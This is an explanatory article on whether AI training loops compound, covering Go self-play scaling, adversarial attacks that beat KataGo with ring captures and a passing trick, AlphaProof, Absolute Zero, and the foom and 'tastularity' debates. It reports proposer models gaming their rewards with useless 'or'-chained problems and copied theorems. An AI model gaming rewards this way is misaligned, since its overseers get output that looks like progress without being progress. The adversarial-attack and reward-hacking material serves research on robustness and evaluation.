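Suppose the current policy always takes the full point, so *V* = 2. Looking one step ahead, the player compares 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for the full point with 0.4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 for the smaller amount, and switches to the smaller amount. The new policy is worth 4. On a graph, this is a Newton step. The higher of the two lines at *V* = 2 is 0.4 + 0.9*V*, and following it to where it equals *V* gives 4. Updating the estimate without working out the new policy's full value would give 2.2, then 2.38, then 2.54, closing a tenth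 of the remaining gap each time.

The method doubled the value in one round, but another round of lookahead at *V* = 4 compares 3 with 4 and changes nothing. It could keep making gains of the same size only on a problem with no best solution.

Bertsekas goes further, arguing that the lookahead done during play largely determines the quality of play, while earlier training has the secondary role of supplying the starting point. The 2,130 points that search added to AlphaGo Zero's network fit this view. However, Newton's method is reliably fast only from a good starting point. *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) objects that there seems to be no general rule for choosing one, and that the known conditions for fast convergence are hard to check in decision problems. The evidence that the method works, including the evidence from AlphaZero, is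 mainly experimental. The method failed in Nim, where the starting point was a value network no better than guessing.

The guarantee of improvement also depends on which values the lookahead uses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that lookahead from the true value of a policy never makes that policy worse, but lookahead from an arbitrary estimate can. Deeper lookahead helps by shrinking the error in the estimate. If each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, looking ℓ steps ahead multiplies the error by at most γ^ℓ, so ten steps at γ = 0.9 leave at most about a third of it. Go has no such discount, because a win counts the same however long it takes. The bound therefore does not guarantee any reduction in error, and deep search is only certain to help when it reaches the end of the game.

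### What more computing buys

In Hex, Jones measured a steady gain of about 500 Elo per tenfold increase in computation for the best programs at each budget. Each training run had its own plateau, and small networks stopped improving well before perfect play.

The growth was also predictable. Curves fitted to small boards forecast the results on larger ones, and the forecast error shrank exponentially as Jones added more board sizes to the fit. Strength did not jump suddenly, though before the experiments it was unclear whether it would do so when a program learned some key idea. Jones compares the pattern to a game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins. In that game, too, a player with twice the computation wins two thirds of the time.

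More training could replace search only until the search was down to a single position. Jones was initially surprised that search, which needs far less computation in total, could replace training so easily, and suggested that this is because search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that may arise.

Gains from search also level off. When Jones gave a trained network search trees of between 1 and 512 positions, its rating followed an S-shaped curve like those of the training runs. The training runs had all used trees of 64 positions, so the differences in rating came entirely from search during play. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted these measurements with a formula that smoothly joins several power laws, and accurately extrapolated the ratings to larger amounts of search.

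Neumann and Gros later found a similar relation between rating and computation in Connect Four and Pentago, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts. They also showed that strength scales with network size, which makes it possible to choose the network size that gives the highest rating for a given computing budget. They state the result in terms of *Bradley-Terry strength*, a number assigned to each player so that the ratio of two players' numbers gives the odds of one beating the other. If Elo rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in computation, Bradley-Terry strength is proportional to a power of the computation. For Jones's gain of 500 points, the exponent is 500/400, or 1.25.

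Gains that depend on the logarithm of computation cannot compound unless the supply of computation grows exponentially, and better play does not increase that supply. A stronger network makes each training game more useful, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to generate one, and the measured curve already includes the benefit of better games. In research, however, the loop's output could include faster training methods, which would add to the supply.

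#### How near is perfect play in Go?

The Hex curves have a visible ceiling because another program can play perfectly on small boards. Nobody knows what perfect play looks like on a full-size Go board, so AlphaGo Zero's curve may have flattened because the program was approaching perfect play, or only because it was approaching the limit of its network.

Strong Go programs are still correcting errors on the 9x9 board, which has less than a quarter of the points of the full one. The open-source program KataGo trains in much the same way as AlphaZero, and its developer uses it to compute books of opening moves. Its 7x7 books may be close to optimal, but 9x9 remains much harder. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes an expansion of the 9x9 books by about 70 per cent. Most of the lines that led to a draw in earlier versions still did, but the evaluations of some other variations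 changed considerably.

On the full-size board, a handicap match gives a very rough idea of the gap between the programs and people. In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The head start was worth about 18.5 points and gave Shin a 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. Shin had five hours, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Three games under such unequal conditions cannot measure the gap or the programs' distance from perfect play, but they suggest that, nine years after AlphaGo Zero, two stones can still be enough for the top human player to beat a program.

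### Positions that self-play rarely produced

Elo ratings assume that strength is *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C. Jones calls this assumption the system's central limitation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an exception. The programs trained for that paper beat KataGo almost every time but lose to amateurs, even though KataGo beats the best professionals.

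The method adapts the self-play loop to attack KataGo. The attacking program, the *adversary*, plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. Its search predicts KataGo's replies with KataGo's network instead of its own. The adversary starts from random play and faces progressively stronger versions of KataGo, with progressively more search. It has no access to the network's internals, but it can query the network's output on any position.

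The first adversary exploited a quirk of scoring by tricking KataGo into passing when the game looked won, then passing too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, stones that a human player would treat as dead still count, so KataGo lost the territory around them. This adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

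They trained a second adversary against the modified program. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unmodified program running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 82 per cent of games with one million simulations and 72 per cent with ten million, although these figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on expensive consumer hardware. Training the adversary took 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

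KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and fell only shortly before the capture, often just one move before. Search could not correct this because it relied on the same mistaken evaluations. People could also exploit the mistake without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

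Other self-play programs had the same weakness. The adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo without having trained against either. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win no games against these programs. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer David Wu, writing as lightvector, recalls testing several such programs in about 2020 or 2021 and finding the weakness in all of them. Training the programs separately had not removed it, because each had learned from opponents that made the same mistake.

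Ideal self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but only if it explores every kind of position. In practice, a program sees only the positions that it and its copies tend to reach. If neither player can attack a ring of stones effectively, the ring usually survives, the value network learns that rings are safe, and the next round of games reinforces that estimate. Random noise at the root of the search tree may produce one unusual move, but capturing a ring takes a long sequence of them.

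### How far the defences have closed the gap

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked well against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network running only 32 simulations. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47 per cent of its games against the same network running 4,096 simulations.

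Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more.

| Program under attack | Defence | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | games starting from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more training on such positions | 4,096 | 65% |
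| KataGo, December 2023 | same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo variant | nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different adversaries with different amounts of training, so they do not form a trend. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the safety organisation FAR.AI. Every defended program in the table lost to a new adversary while using far more than the 64 simulations that Tseng and colleagues estimate KataGo needs to be superhuman.

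They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. The adversary set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade the move. KataGo made this mistake even though its input includes the moves this rule forbids. The adversary was trained with 6 per cent of the computation used to train the December 2023 network, and won 91 per cent of games against that network at 512 simulations. More search reduced this adversary's win rate more than it reduced those of the ring attacks.

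The nine rounds of attack and defence come closest to a self-play loop with a more varied opponent. In each round, the program played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained to beat the improved program. The program learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, losing only a few per cent of games. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's computation, won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence did make the program harder to attack. The new attacks were still rings, differing mainly in size, location and the stones inside them. A person would hardly notice these differences, but the network's defence against one ring did not carry over to the next.

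Wu had suggested that the type of network was at fault, because convolutional networks build up their judgement from local patterns and might misjudge a large group. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 simulations per move, but even when it used twice that number, an adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games. They also cite other researchers' finding that a mixture of the two designs was more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

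Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause, because a program that only plays an equally strong opponent with the same way of reasoning has little incentive to explore. Training against a varied population of opponents might help, but it would take more computation. In their experiment, finding new attacks already took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

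## AlphaProof and Absolute Zero: loops with a checker but no opponent

Mathematical proof and computer programming give a training loop almost everything that Go does, but not an opponent. The rules are complete and never change, and a program can check any answer exactly. However, a self-play opponent improves along with the player, while a list of theorems stays the same however good the prover becomes, so a person or a program has to find new problems.

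A problem's difficulty matters because a program can learn from a checker only if some of its attempts pass. Suppose a program makes eight attempts at each problem and trains on the ones that pass. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the program gets at least one correct answer to 57 per cent of the problems. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, this falls to 0.8 per cent, and almost all the computing produces nothing to train on. The program also learns little from problems it always solves. The useful problems are the ones it solves some of the time, and these get harder as the program improves.

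### Proof as a game for one player

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, a system that combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. A paper in *Nature* gave the details in November 2025. AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language for stating theorems and proving them step by step. Each step is a *tactic*, such as starting an induction or rewriting an expression. Lean either rejects the tactic or applies it and lists what remains to be proved. When nothing remains, the proof is complete and correct.

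To prove that *n*(*n* + 1) is even for every whole number *n* ≥ 0, a prover can apply an induction tactic, which replaces the statement with two goals. The first is that 0 × 1 is even, which one more tactic can prove. The second is that if *n*(*n* + 1) is even, then so is (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2). This takes a little more work, because the prover has to use the fact that the second product exceeds the first by 2(*n* + 1).

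AlphaProof treats unfinished proofs as board positions and tactics as moves, according to *AlphaProof Paper* (domrigby, 2025), a set of notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on both AlphaProof and AlphaGo Zero. The language model is the policy that proposes tactics, and a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's explores where they lead.

When a tactic splits a goal into several, the prover must prove all of them, so the search must now pass back the result of the hardest one. In the example, if the first goal looks almost certain and the second looks doubtful, the induction step is as doubtful as the second goal. Similarly, a move in Go is only as good as its result against the opponent's best reply. The hardest goal takes the opponent's place in this calculation, but it doesn't get harder as the prover improves.

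Mistakes are also harder to recover from in proofs than in games. A weak move in Go usually leaves a position that the player can still win, but a bad tactic can leave a goal that is false. For instance, proving that *n* is even would be enough, but that is false for every odd *n*, so a search that pursues it will never finish.

The language model trains on each proof that the search finds and Lean verifies, and then proposes better tactics for harder problems. In the terms used for Hex, the search is the expert and the language model is the apprentice.

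### Where AlphaProof's problems came from

People have written few formal proofs but many problems in ordinary mathematical language. Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate such problems into Lean and applied it to about a million of them. A Nature Asia (2025) summary of the *Nature* paper reports that this produced 80 million formal statements, about 80 per problem.

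A language model will make errors when it translates problems, and some of the translated statements will be false. AlphaProof can still train on them because it tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. Lean checks each proof against the formal statement, so a proof or disproof of a mistranslated problem is still valid for the statement as translated.

The collection's wide range of difficulty replaces the opponent. A weak model can solve the easy statements, and it can solve more of the others as it improves. The replacement is imperfect because the collection has a hardest problem, whereas a Go program's next opponent does not come from a collection.

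A very hard problem may be too far from anything the model can already prove. For such a problem, AlphaProof runs the training loop again while trying to solve it. It generates variations of the problem, such as special cases or versions with an added assumption that makes the proof easier. It trains on the proofs it finds for these variations and continues until it can prove the original.

### The 2024 Olympiad

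The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school pupils with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and a number theory problem, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined 28 points out of 42 was a silver-medal score, one point below gold. AlphaProof earned 21 of those points.

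The systems worked under different conditions from the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others. The main training had run for weeks beforehand, on millions of problems. Google DeepMind reports compute only as elapsed time, which does not show how much hardware ran in parallel.

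Three solved problems are good evidence that the loop can work without an opponent, but a single final score cannot show whether its gains were levelling off. Nature Asia notes that the researchers acknowledge the system's limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

### Why tree search transfers poorly to ordinary language

Most language models reason in ordinary text, not in Lean, and AlphaZero's search is hard to apply to ordinary text. Jang gives two reasons for this difficulty in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview.

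The first problem is that a language model will almost never produce the same step twice. AlphaZero's search tries the same move many times and averages the results, which is practical in Go because a position has at most 361 moves. But a 20-word sentence with just two equally likely choices for each word has about a million versions, and if a program samples 800 of them, there is about a 74 per cent chance that no two are identical. Each step then has one visit and one result, with nothing to average. The visit counts used to train the Hex network would also give every sampled sentence the same target of 1/800, which would only train the model to reproduce what it already does.

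Many of the million sentences mean the same thing, so a program could group them, but it would need a way to judge which ones are equivalent. This is easier in Lean, where two differently worded tactics that leave exactly the same goals have had the same effect.

The second reason is that partial answers are hard to value. A half-finished argument in ordinary language may read well without leading to a solution. Jang also suspects that AlphaZero's rule for choosing moves would favour obvious thoughts that are correct but do not help solve the problem.

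Without a reliable value for each step, training has to rely on whether the final answer is right. If it is, the usual methods make every part of the response more likely, including detours and harmless mistakes. A response may contain more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, and all of them are judged by that one result. In Go, by contrast, search supplies a better target at every move.

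Google researchers tried tree-structured reasoning in about 2023 or 2024 without a decisive result, but Jang expects some form of looking ahead to return. Mathematics seems a better candidate for this kind of search than, say, a business negotiation, because it is easier to go back and see which path failed. Language models already do something like this in their own text when they abandon one approach and try another, although no separate procedure keeps count of the branches.

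### Absolute Zero: one model writes the tasks and solves them

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drops both the tree search and the supply of human problems. One language model writes small programming tasks as the *proposer* and attempts them as the *solver*. Python serves as the checker, because running a program shows what it does.

Every task starts from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for it. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

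- In *deduction*, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it. Any input that works counts as correct.
- In *induction*, it sees a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs, and writes a program. The other half stays hidden as a test, so a program that merely lists the examples will fail.

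Absolute Zero starts with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. For each new task, the proposer sees several of its earlier tasks and is told to write something different. The system then runs the proposed program twice and discards it if it crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives two different outputs.

The difficulty reward takes the opponent's place. The solver attempts each task several times, and the proposer's reward is 1 minus the share of successful attempts, or 0 if every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a task solved twice gives a reward of 0.75, and a task solved seven times gives 0.125.

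The proposer gets a larger reward for a harder task, but only if the solver succeeds at least once, so very hard tasks are risky to propose. If the solver fails each attempt with probability *q*, the average reward over *n* attempts is *q* − *qⁿ*, where *qⁿ* is the chance that every attempt fails. For eight attempts, this peaks at 0.65 when *q* is about 0.74, so the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. As the solver improves, the same tasks earn less and the proposer has to write harder ones.

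The table gives average percentage scores on standard tests before and after training. The models are three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

| Model size | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

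The improvement in mathematics is surprising, since the training tasks were all about code. The 7-billion-parameter model's overall score was 1.8 points above that of the best previous model of its size trained by similar methods on problems that people had collected. A second version, which started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model, scored 46.8, compared with 46.7 for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. So the loop did roughly as well as ordinary training without using tasks written by people.

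Unlike AlphaGo Zero, Absolute Zero started with models already trained on an enormous amount of human text and code. The larger models started with more knowledge and also improved more. On tests resembling the training tasks, the smallest model appeared to level off after about 200 training steps, while the other two were still improving.

Training the proposer helped less than the design might suggest. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and gave the proposer no rewards, the overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4, so most of the gain came from practising on checked tasks rather than from learning to write better ones. A later rerun in *CompassPlay* (2026) had similar results. Training only the solver scored 48.0 on mathematics, against 47.7 for the full method, although the full method was about two points better on coding. The solver-only figures come from a single run.

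### Did the gains level off?

The difficulty reward has a weakness that appears only in longer runs, where the proposer will eventually find and be rewarded for tasks that are hard but useless.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues at Stanford (2026) ran such a loop for far longer than earlier researchers had. They used Lean and a fixed set of 3,323 target problems, from school to undergraduate level. For each target still unsolved, a *conjecturer* wrote a related but simpler problem, and a *solver* attempted both. When the conjecturer was rewarded only for difficulty, it drifted towards long statements that joined several claims with "or". More than 80 per cent of its problems eventually took this form, compared with under 10 per cent of the targets. Lean accepted them as proper problems, and the solver could prove many of them, but they did not help it with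 the targets.

The remedy was a third copy of the model, the *guide*, which scored each new problem on how clearly it was stated and how closely it related to its target. With the guide, the 7-billion-parameter solver outperformed a version of the same prover almost a hundred times its size. This comparison favors the small model, which after 200 rounds had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and learned along the way, while the large one had four attempts and no training on the targets. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets is a fairer comparison. It never solved 1,346 of the problems, and self-play eventually solved almost 10 per cent of those.

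Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved:

share solved = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the share solved at the start, *C* is the number of proofs attempted, *M* marks the middle of the curve, *B* sets its steepness and *A* is the ceiling. Once *C* is much larger than *M*, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by about the same number, 10^*B*, so the gains converge. Any such curve must have a ceiling, because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. The fitted ceiling, however, was 67.1 per cent, which leaves about 1,100 problems unsolved. Self-play did raise the ceiling, which was about 7 per cent lower with reinforcement learning alone.

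The guide accounted for a small part of this, since the ceiling without it was 65.5 per cent. Showing the conjecturer the unsolved problem mattered more. A version without either feature wrote plenty of difficult problems but did no better than plain reinforcement learning. Another test is relevant to AlphaProof, which uses a fixed Gemini model to write variations of a problem while trying to solve it. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training their conjecturer, the solver soon learned to prove most of the problems the conjecturer could write. The solver then ran short of useful practice and fell behind the full method.

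*CompassPlay* addresses the same weakness by measuring usefulness directly. It rewards a task if training on it would push the solver's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on a reference set, which for coding consisted of 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. This beat Absolute Zero's difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. In Lean, the reference was the proof of a theorem that the proposer could see, and the proposer learned to earn reward by copying the theorem. By round 75, 96 per cent of its eligible problems were near copies, many with only the names changed. A penalty for similarity suppressed the copying.

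*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) is the clearest test of whether gains from such a loop compound. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs in Lua and predicted what each would print. Each round added the programs the model got wrong at least once in four tries, with their correct outputs, to a pool, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool. On a new exam of 2,340 programs, the score rose from 8.3 per cent to 8.7, 13.8 and then 16.7. The third round added twice as much new data as the second but produced a smaller gain.

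Schröder then removed the loop. The original model proposed all the tasks at once, and a single round of training on the same amount of data reached 14.6 per cent. The loop's advantage of 2.1 points was too small to be conclusive. Schröder distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. Each round's data came from the previous round's model, but the experiment did not establish that this helped, and there was no sign that the rate of improvement was rising. Most reports of self-improving language models do not include this single-round control.

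Other results follow the same course. *Dr. Zero*, a 2026 project on models that look up information, reported large early gains followed by small refinements. R-Zero is similar to Absolute Zero but replaces the checker with a majority vote among the solver's own answers. *SPADE* (2026) notes that it reached a plateau after a few rounds. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) says several such systems collapse because the proposer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks.

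### What a checker cannot score

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but it doesn't judge whether the statement is interesting. It accepts a correct proof of 1,847 + 2 = 1,849 just as it accepts one of a celebrated theorem, and it accepted the conjecturer's long chains of "or". Bailey and colleagues' loop stayed on course because of human judgment. People had written the target problems, and the researchers had spent a long trial run reading generated problems, noting their flaws and rewording the guide's instructions to mark such problems down, which built some of their own taste into the loop.

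Mathematicians are now arguing publicly about the same gap. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" on 11 September 2026. *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its central claim that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The medallists argue that famous problems were useful milestones because whoever solved one had usually found a new method. They add that turning out true and false propositions ever faster may destroy the fertile soil in which new ideas grow. The statement had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

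The medallists do not deny that AI can solve hard problems, and their objection would stand even if every AI proof were correct. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that their statement appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. OpenAI had already announced what it called the first autonomous solution of a prominent open problem central to a field, and AI has solved more well-known problems since September. The argument has moved quickly since the Leiden Declaration, which more than 150 experts signed and which, according to Futurism, warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's ability to solve complex problems.

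Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but notes that standards of understanding have changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Nguyen writes that it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI system's output, as it sometimes does with human work.

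The two sides disagree about whether understanding can come after the proof. If mathematicians can study a machine's proof and extract its ideas, then a loop that only produces correct proofs still gives them something to learn from. If the ideas used to come from struggling to find a proof, a faster prover takes away the chance to develop them. The solved problems can't settle this, because the answer depends on what people manage to do with the proofs over the following years.

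They are also limited evidence about research taste, because people had chosen those problems, in some cases decades earlier, and judged them worth solving. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes knowing at once that a theorem was true and that its proof would be straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to express. Training a loop only on Lean's verdicts does not reward that step, since Lean can check a proof only after somebody has written down the definitions and the statement.

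## The proposal that research taste could feed on itself

Better research taste might make the next improvement in taste easier, because a researcher who learns more from each experiment needs fewer experiments to work out how to train a better researcher. A stronger Go program, by contrast, doesn't need less compute to generate its next training game. The case for self-accelerating AI research depends on this difference, although people debating it drew on AlphaGo Zero almost as soon as DeepMind published the program.

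### The 2017 exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI system could rapidly outgrow the abilities of the rest of the world, which they called "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky counted the new Go program as evidence for foom. He recalled that Hanson had expected progress in any field to depend on accumulated knowledge of that field and on specialised components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it, and a single laboratory built it with a simpler design than its predecessors.

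Within about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far above human level. Yudkowsky's main argument for foom had been that an AI system could improve itself, but these gains came from people improving and simplifying the design. He concluded that gains resembling foom don't require self-improvement.

Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. Sceptics could still argue that the wider world contains many facts that people gathered over centuries and that are hard to learn however fast an AI thinks. He asked them to write that assumption down so that later evidence could count against it.

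Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Methods for sorting lists and fitting straight lines to data also give superhuman results on a wide range of tasks, yet decades of such tools had not produced anything close to a general intelligence. People solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and the hard part is usually managing the complication. Hanson also argued that a program that plays one game is weak evidence about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those of the whole economy. In an earlier post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson had compared a Go program to a single product, where one small team's breakthrough can make a big difference. A general AI would have a scope more like a nation's, and nations grow steadily because their growth comes from many small innovations.

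The Go results fit both positions. They are good evidence that a loop with exact rules can pass the best people within days, but poor evidence of compounding, since AlphaGo Zero's gains slowed as training went on. Later versions of the argument avoid part of Hanson's objection by making a narrower claim, that AI only has to become extremely good at AI research, and the broader abilities should come from the better systems this research produces.

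### Kokotajlo's argument from differences between people

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, stated the narrower claim in terms of research taste in *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online exchange with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. "Tastularity" blends "taste" with "singularity", the point at which a growth formula goes to infinity.

1. Taste sets how much a researcher learns from an average experiment.
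2. People differ greatly in taste. The very best professional researchers may have about ten times as much as those at the 90th percentile, depending on the field, and the distribution shows no sign of running into an upper limit.
3. The causes of these differences are small. The best researchers have almost the same brain size, genes and amount of experience as the merely very good ones.
4. There is therefore a lot of room above the best people. A human population trillions of times larger would include researchers with brains much like ours and ten or more times the taste of anyone alive. Minds that differ from ours by up to a thousandfold in size or experience could have far more.
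5. Taste translates fairly directly into research speed, because it reduces the number of experiments needed. With enough of it, a researcher could work out the next design from experiments that others had already run.
6. An AI researcher as good as the best people could then work on doubling its own taste, and afterwards on doubling it again. If the second doubling takes less time than the first, and the third less than the second, taste grows faster and faster until something stops it.

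Kokotajlo added that taste alone does not have to be enough. Faster thinking, more copies working in parallel and better coding would also speed up research, and together these gains might be enough.

The tenfold gap in the second step is an impression. Differences in achievement also probably exaggerate differences in taste, because achievement depends on luck, colleagues and access to computing as well. The forecasting model that Kokotajlo's organisation later built uses a smaller spread, in which a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. It assumes that each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.5, so a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has only a little more than twice the taste of one at the 90th.

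Even with this smaller spread, if a group of 1,000 researchers became a trillion times larger, the best of them would be about eight standard deviations above the median instead of three, and would have about eight times the taste of the present best. That is close to Kokotajlo's estimate, though nobody knows whether the pattern holds so far beyond anyone who has ever lived. Selection would be a slow way to find such researchers, since a trillionfold search yields only three doublings of taste. Training might reach that level much faster, but we can't tell how much faster from differences between people.

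The fifth step is also limited. Some results, such as how a new training method performs at ten times the usual scale, cannot be inferred from past experiments because nobody has run anything similar.

Whether growth runs away depends on the sixth step, which concerns how much harder each doubling is than the last. The earlier steps do not establish it, because they concern how far taste could rise. Go also had a lot of room above the best human players, and AlphaGo Zero's gains still shrank.

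### Greenblatt's reply: train models to predict experiments

Greenblatt broadly agreed with Kokotajlo but expected a modest effect. Greenblatt's model of AI progress converts improvements in algorithms into research labour, most simply by running more copies. If an improvement halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same hardware supports twice as many, so labour rises in proportion to the improvement, with an exponent of 1.0. Taste offers a second way to use the improvement, by making each unit of thinking more productive. Greenblatt's best guess was that this raises the exponent to about 1.3, so that a twofold improvement yields about 2.5 times the labour. Having a second route also makes returns diminish more slowly, because researchers can work on whichever route has easier gains left. Greenblatt had no strong view on how much taste in particular adds.

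Greenblatt also suggested how to train taste. A language model would learn to predict the results of small and large experiments, then use its predictions to estimate how much information each proposed experiment would provide. An experiment with a 50 per cent chance of success yields one bit of information, while one with a 99 per cent chance yields about 0.08 of a bit. If both need the same resources and bear on equally important decisions, the laboratory should run the first and skip the second. A model can practise on tens of thousands of experiments, which a person can hardly do, and every result provides clean feedback.

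Training a model to predict experimental results would give research something like the fixed scoring of a board game, at least for one skill. It would train mainly what *TastyBench* calls tactical taste, because a model can predict an experiment's result perfectly without knowing whether the question was worth asking. The feedback would also cost far more than in Go, where the program generated millions of games to learn from. Somebody has to pay for each experiment at least once before a model can practise on it.

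### How much harder each doubling may be

Simple arithmetic shows what the sixth step requires. Suppose each doubling of taste doubles the speed of research and takes *g* times as much research work as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × *g*/2 months, because it involves *g* times the work at twice the speed. Every later doubling also takes *g*/2 times as long as the one before it.

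| Increase in difficulty, *g* | First doubling | Second | Third | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9 months | 6.75 months | 45 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.4 | 12 months | 14.4 months | 17.3 months | 26 years |
| 3 | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 113 years |

With *g* = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings fits into 48 months. The formula makes taste infinite after four years, so in practice taste reaches some limit the formula leaves out. With *g* = 2, taste doubles every year indefinitely. With *g* = 3, it still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and after ten years taste has risen about 21-fold, compared with 1,024-fold at *g* = 2.

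Gains therefore compound as long as *g* is no greater than 2. Each doubling can take more work than the last, as long as it doesn't take more time. The threshold of 2 assumes that doubling taste doubles research speed. If a training run takes a month no matter who chose it, and doubling taste therefore multiplies speed by only 1.5, the threshold falls to 1.5. If labour is the only input that matters, Greenblatt's exponent raises the corresponding threshold for doublings of algorithmic efficiency from 2 to about 2.5.

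*g* also doesn't have to stay constant. If it were 1.5 for the first five doublings and 3 afterwards, taste would rise 32-fold in about three years, and then its growth would slow sharply. During those three years, an observer could not distinguish this growth from a true runaway.

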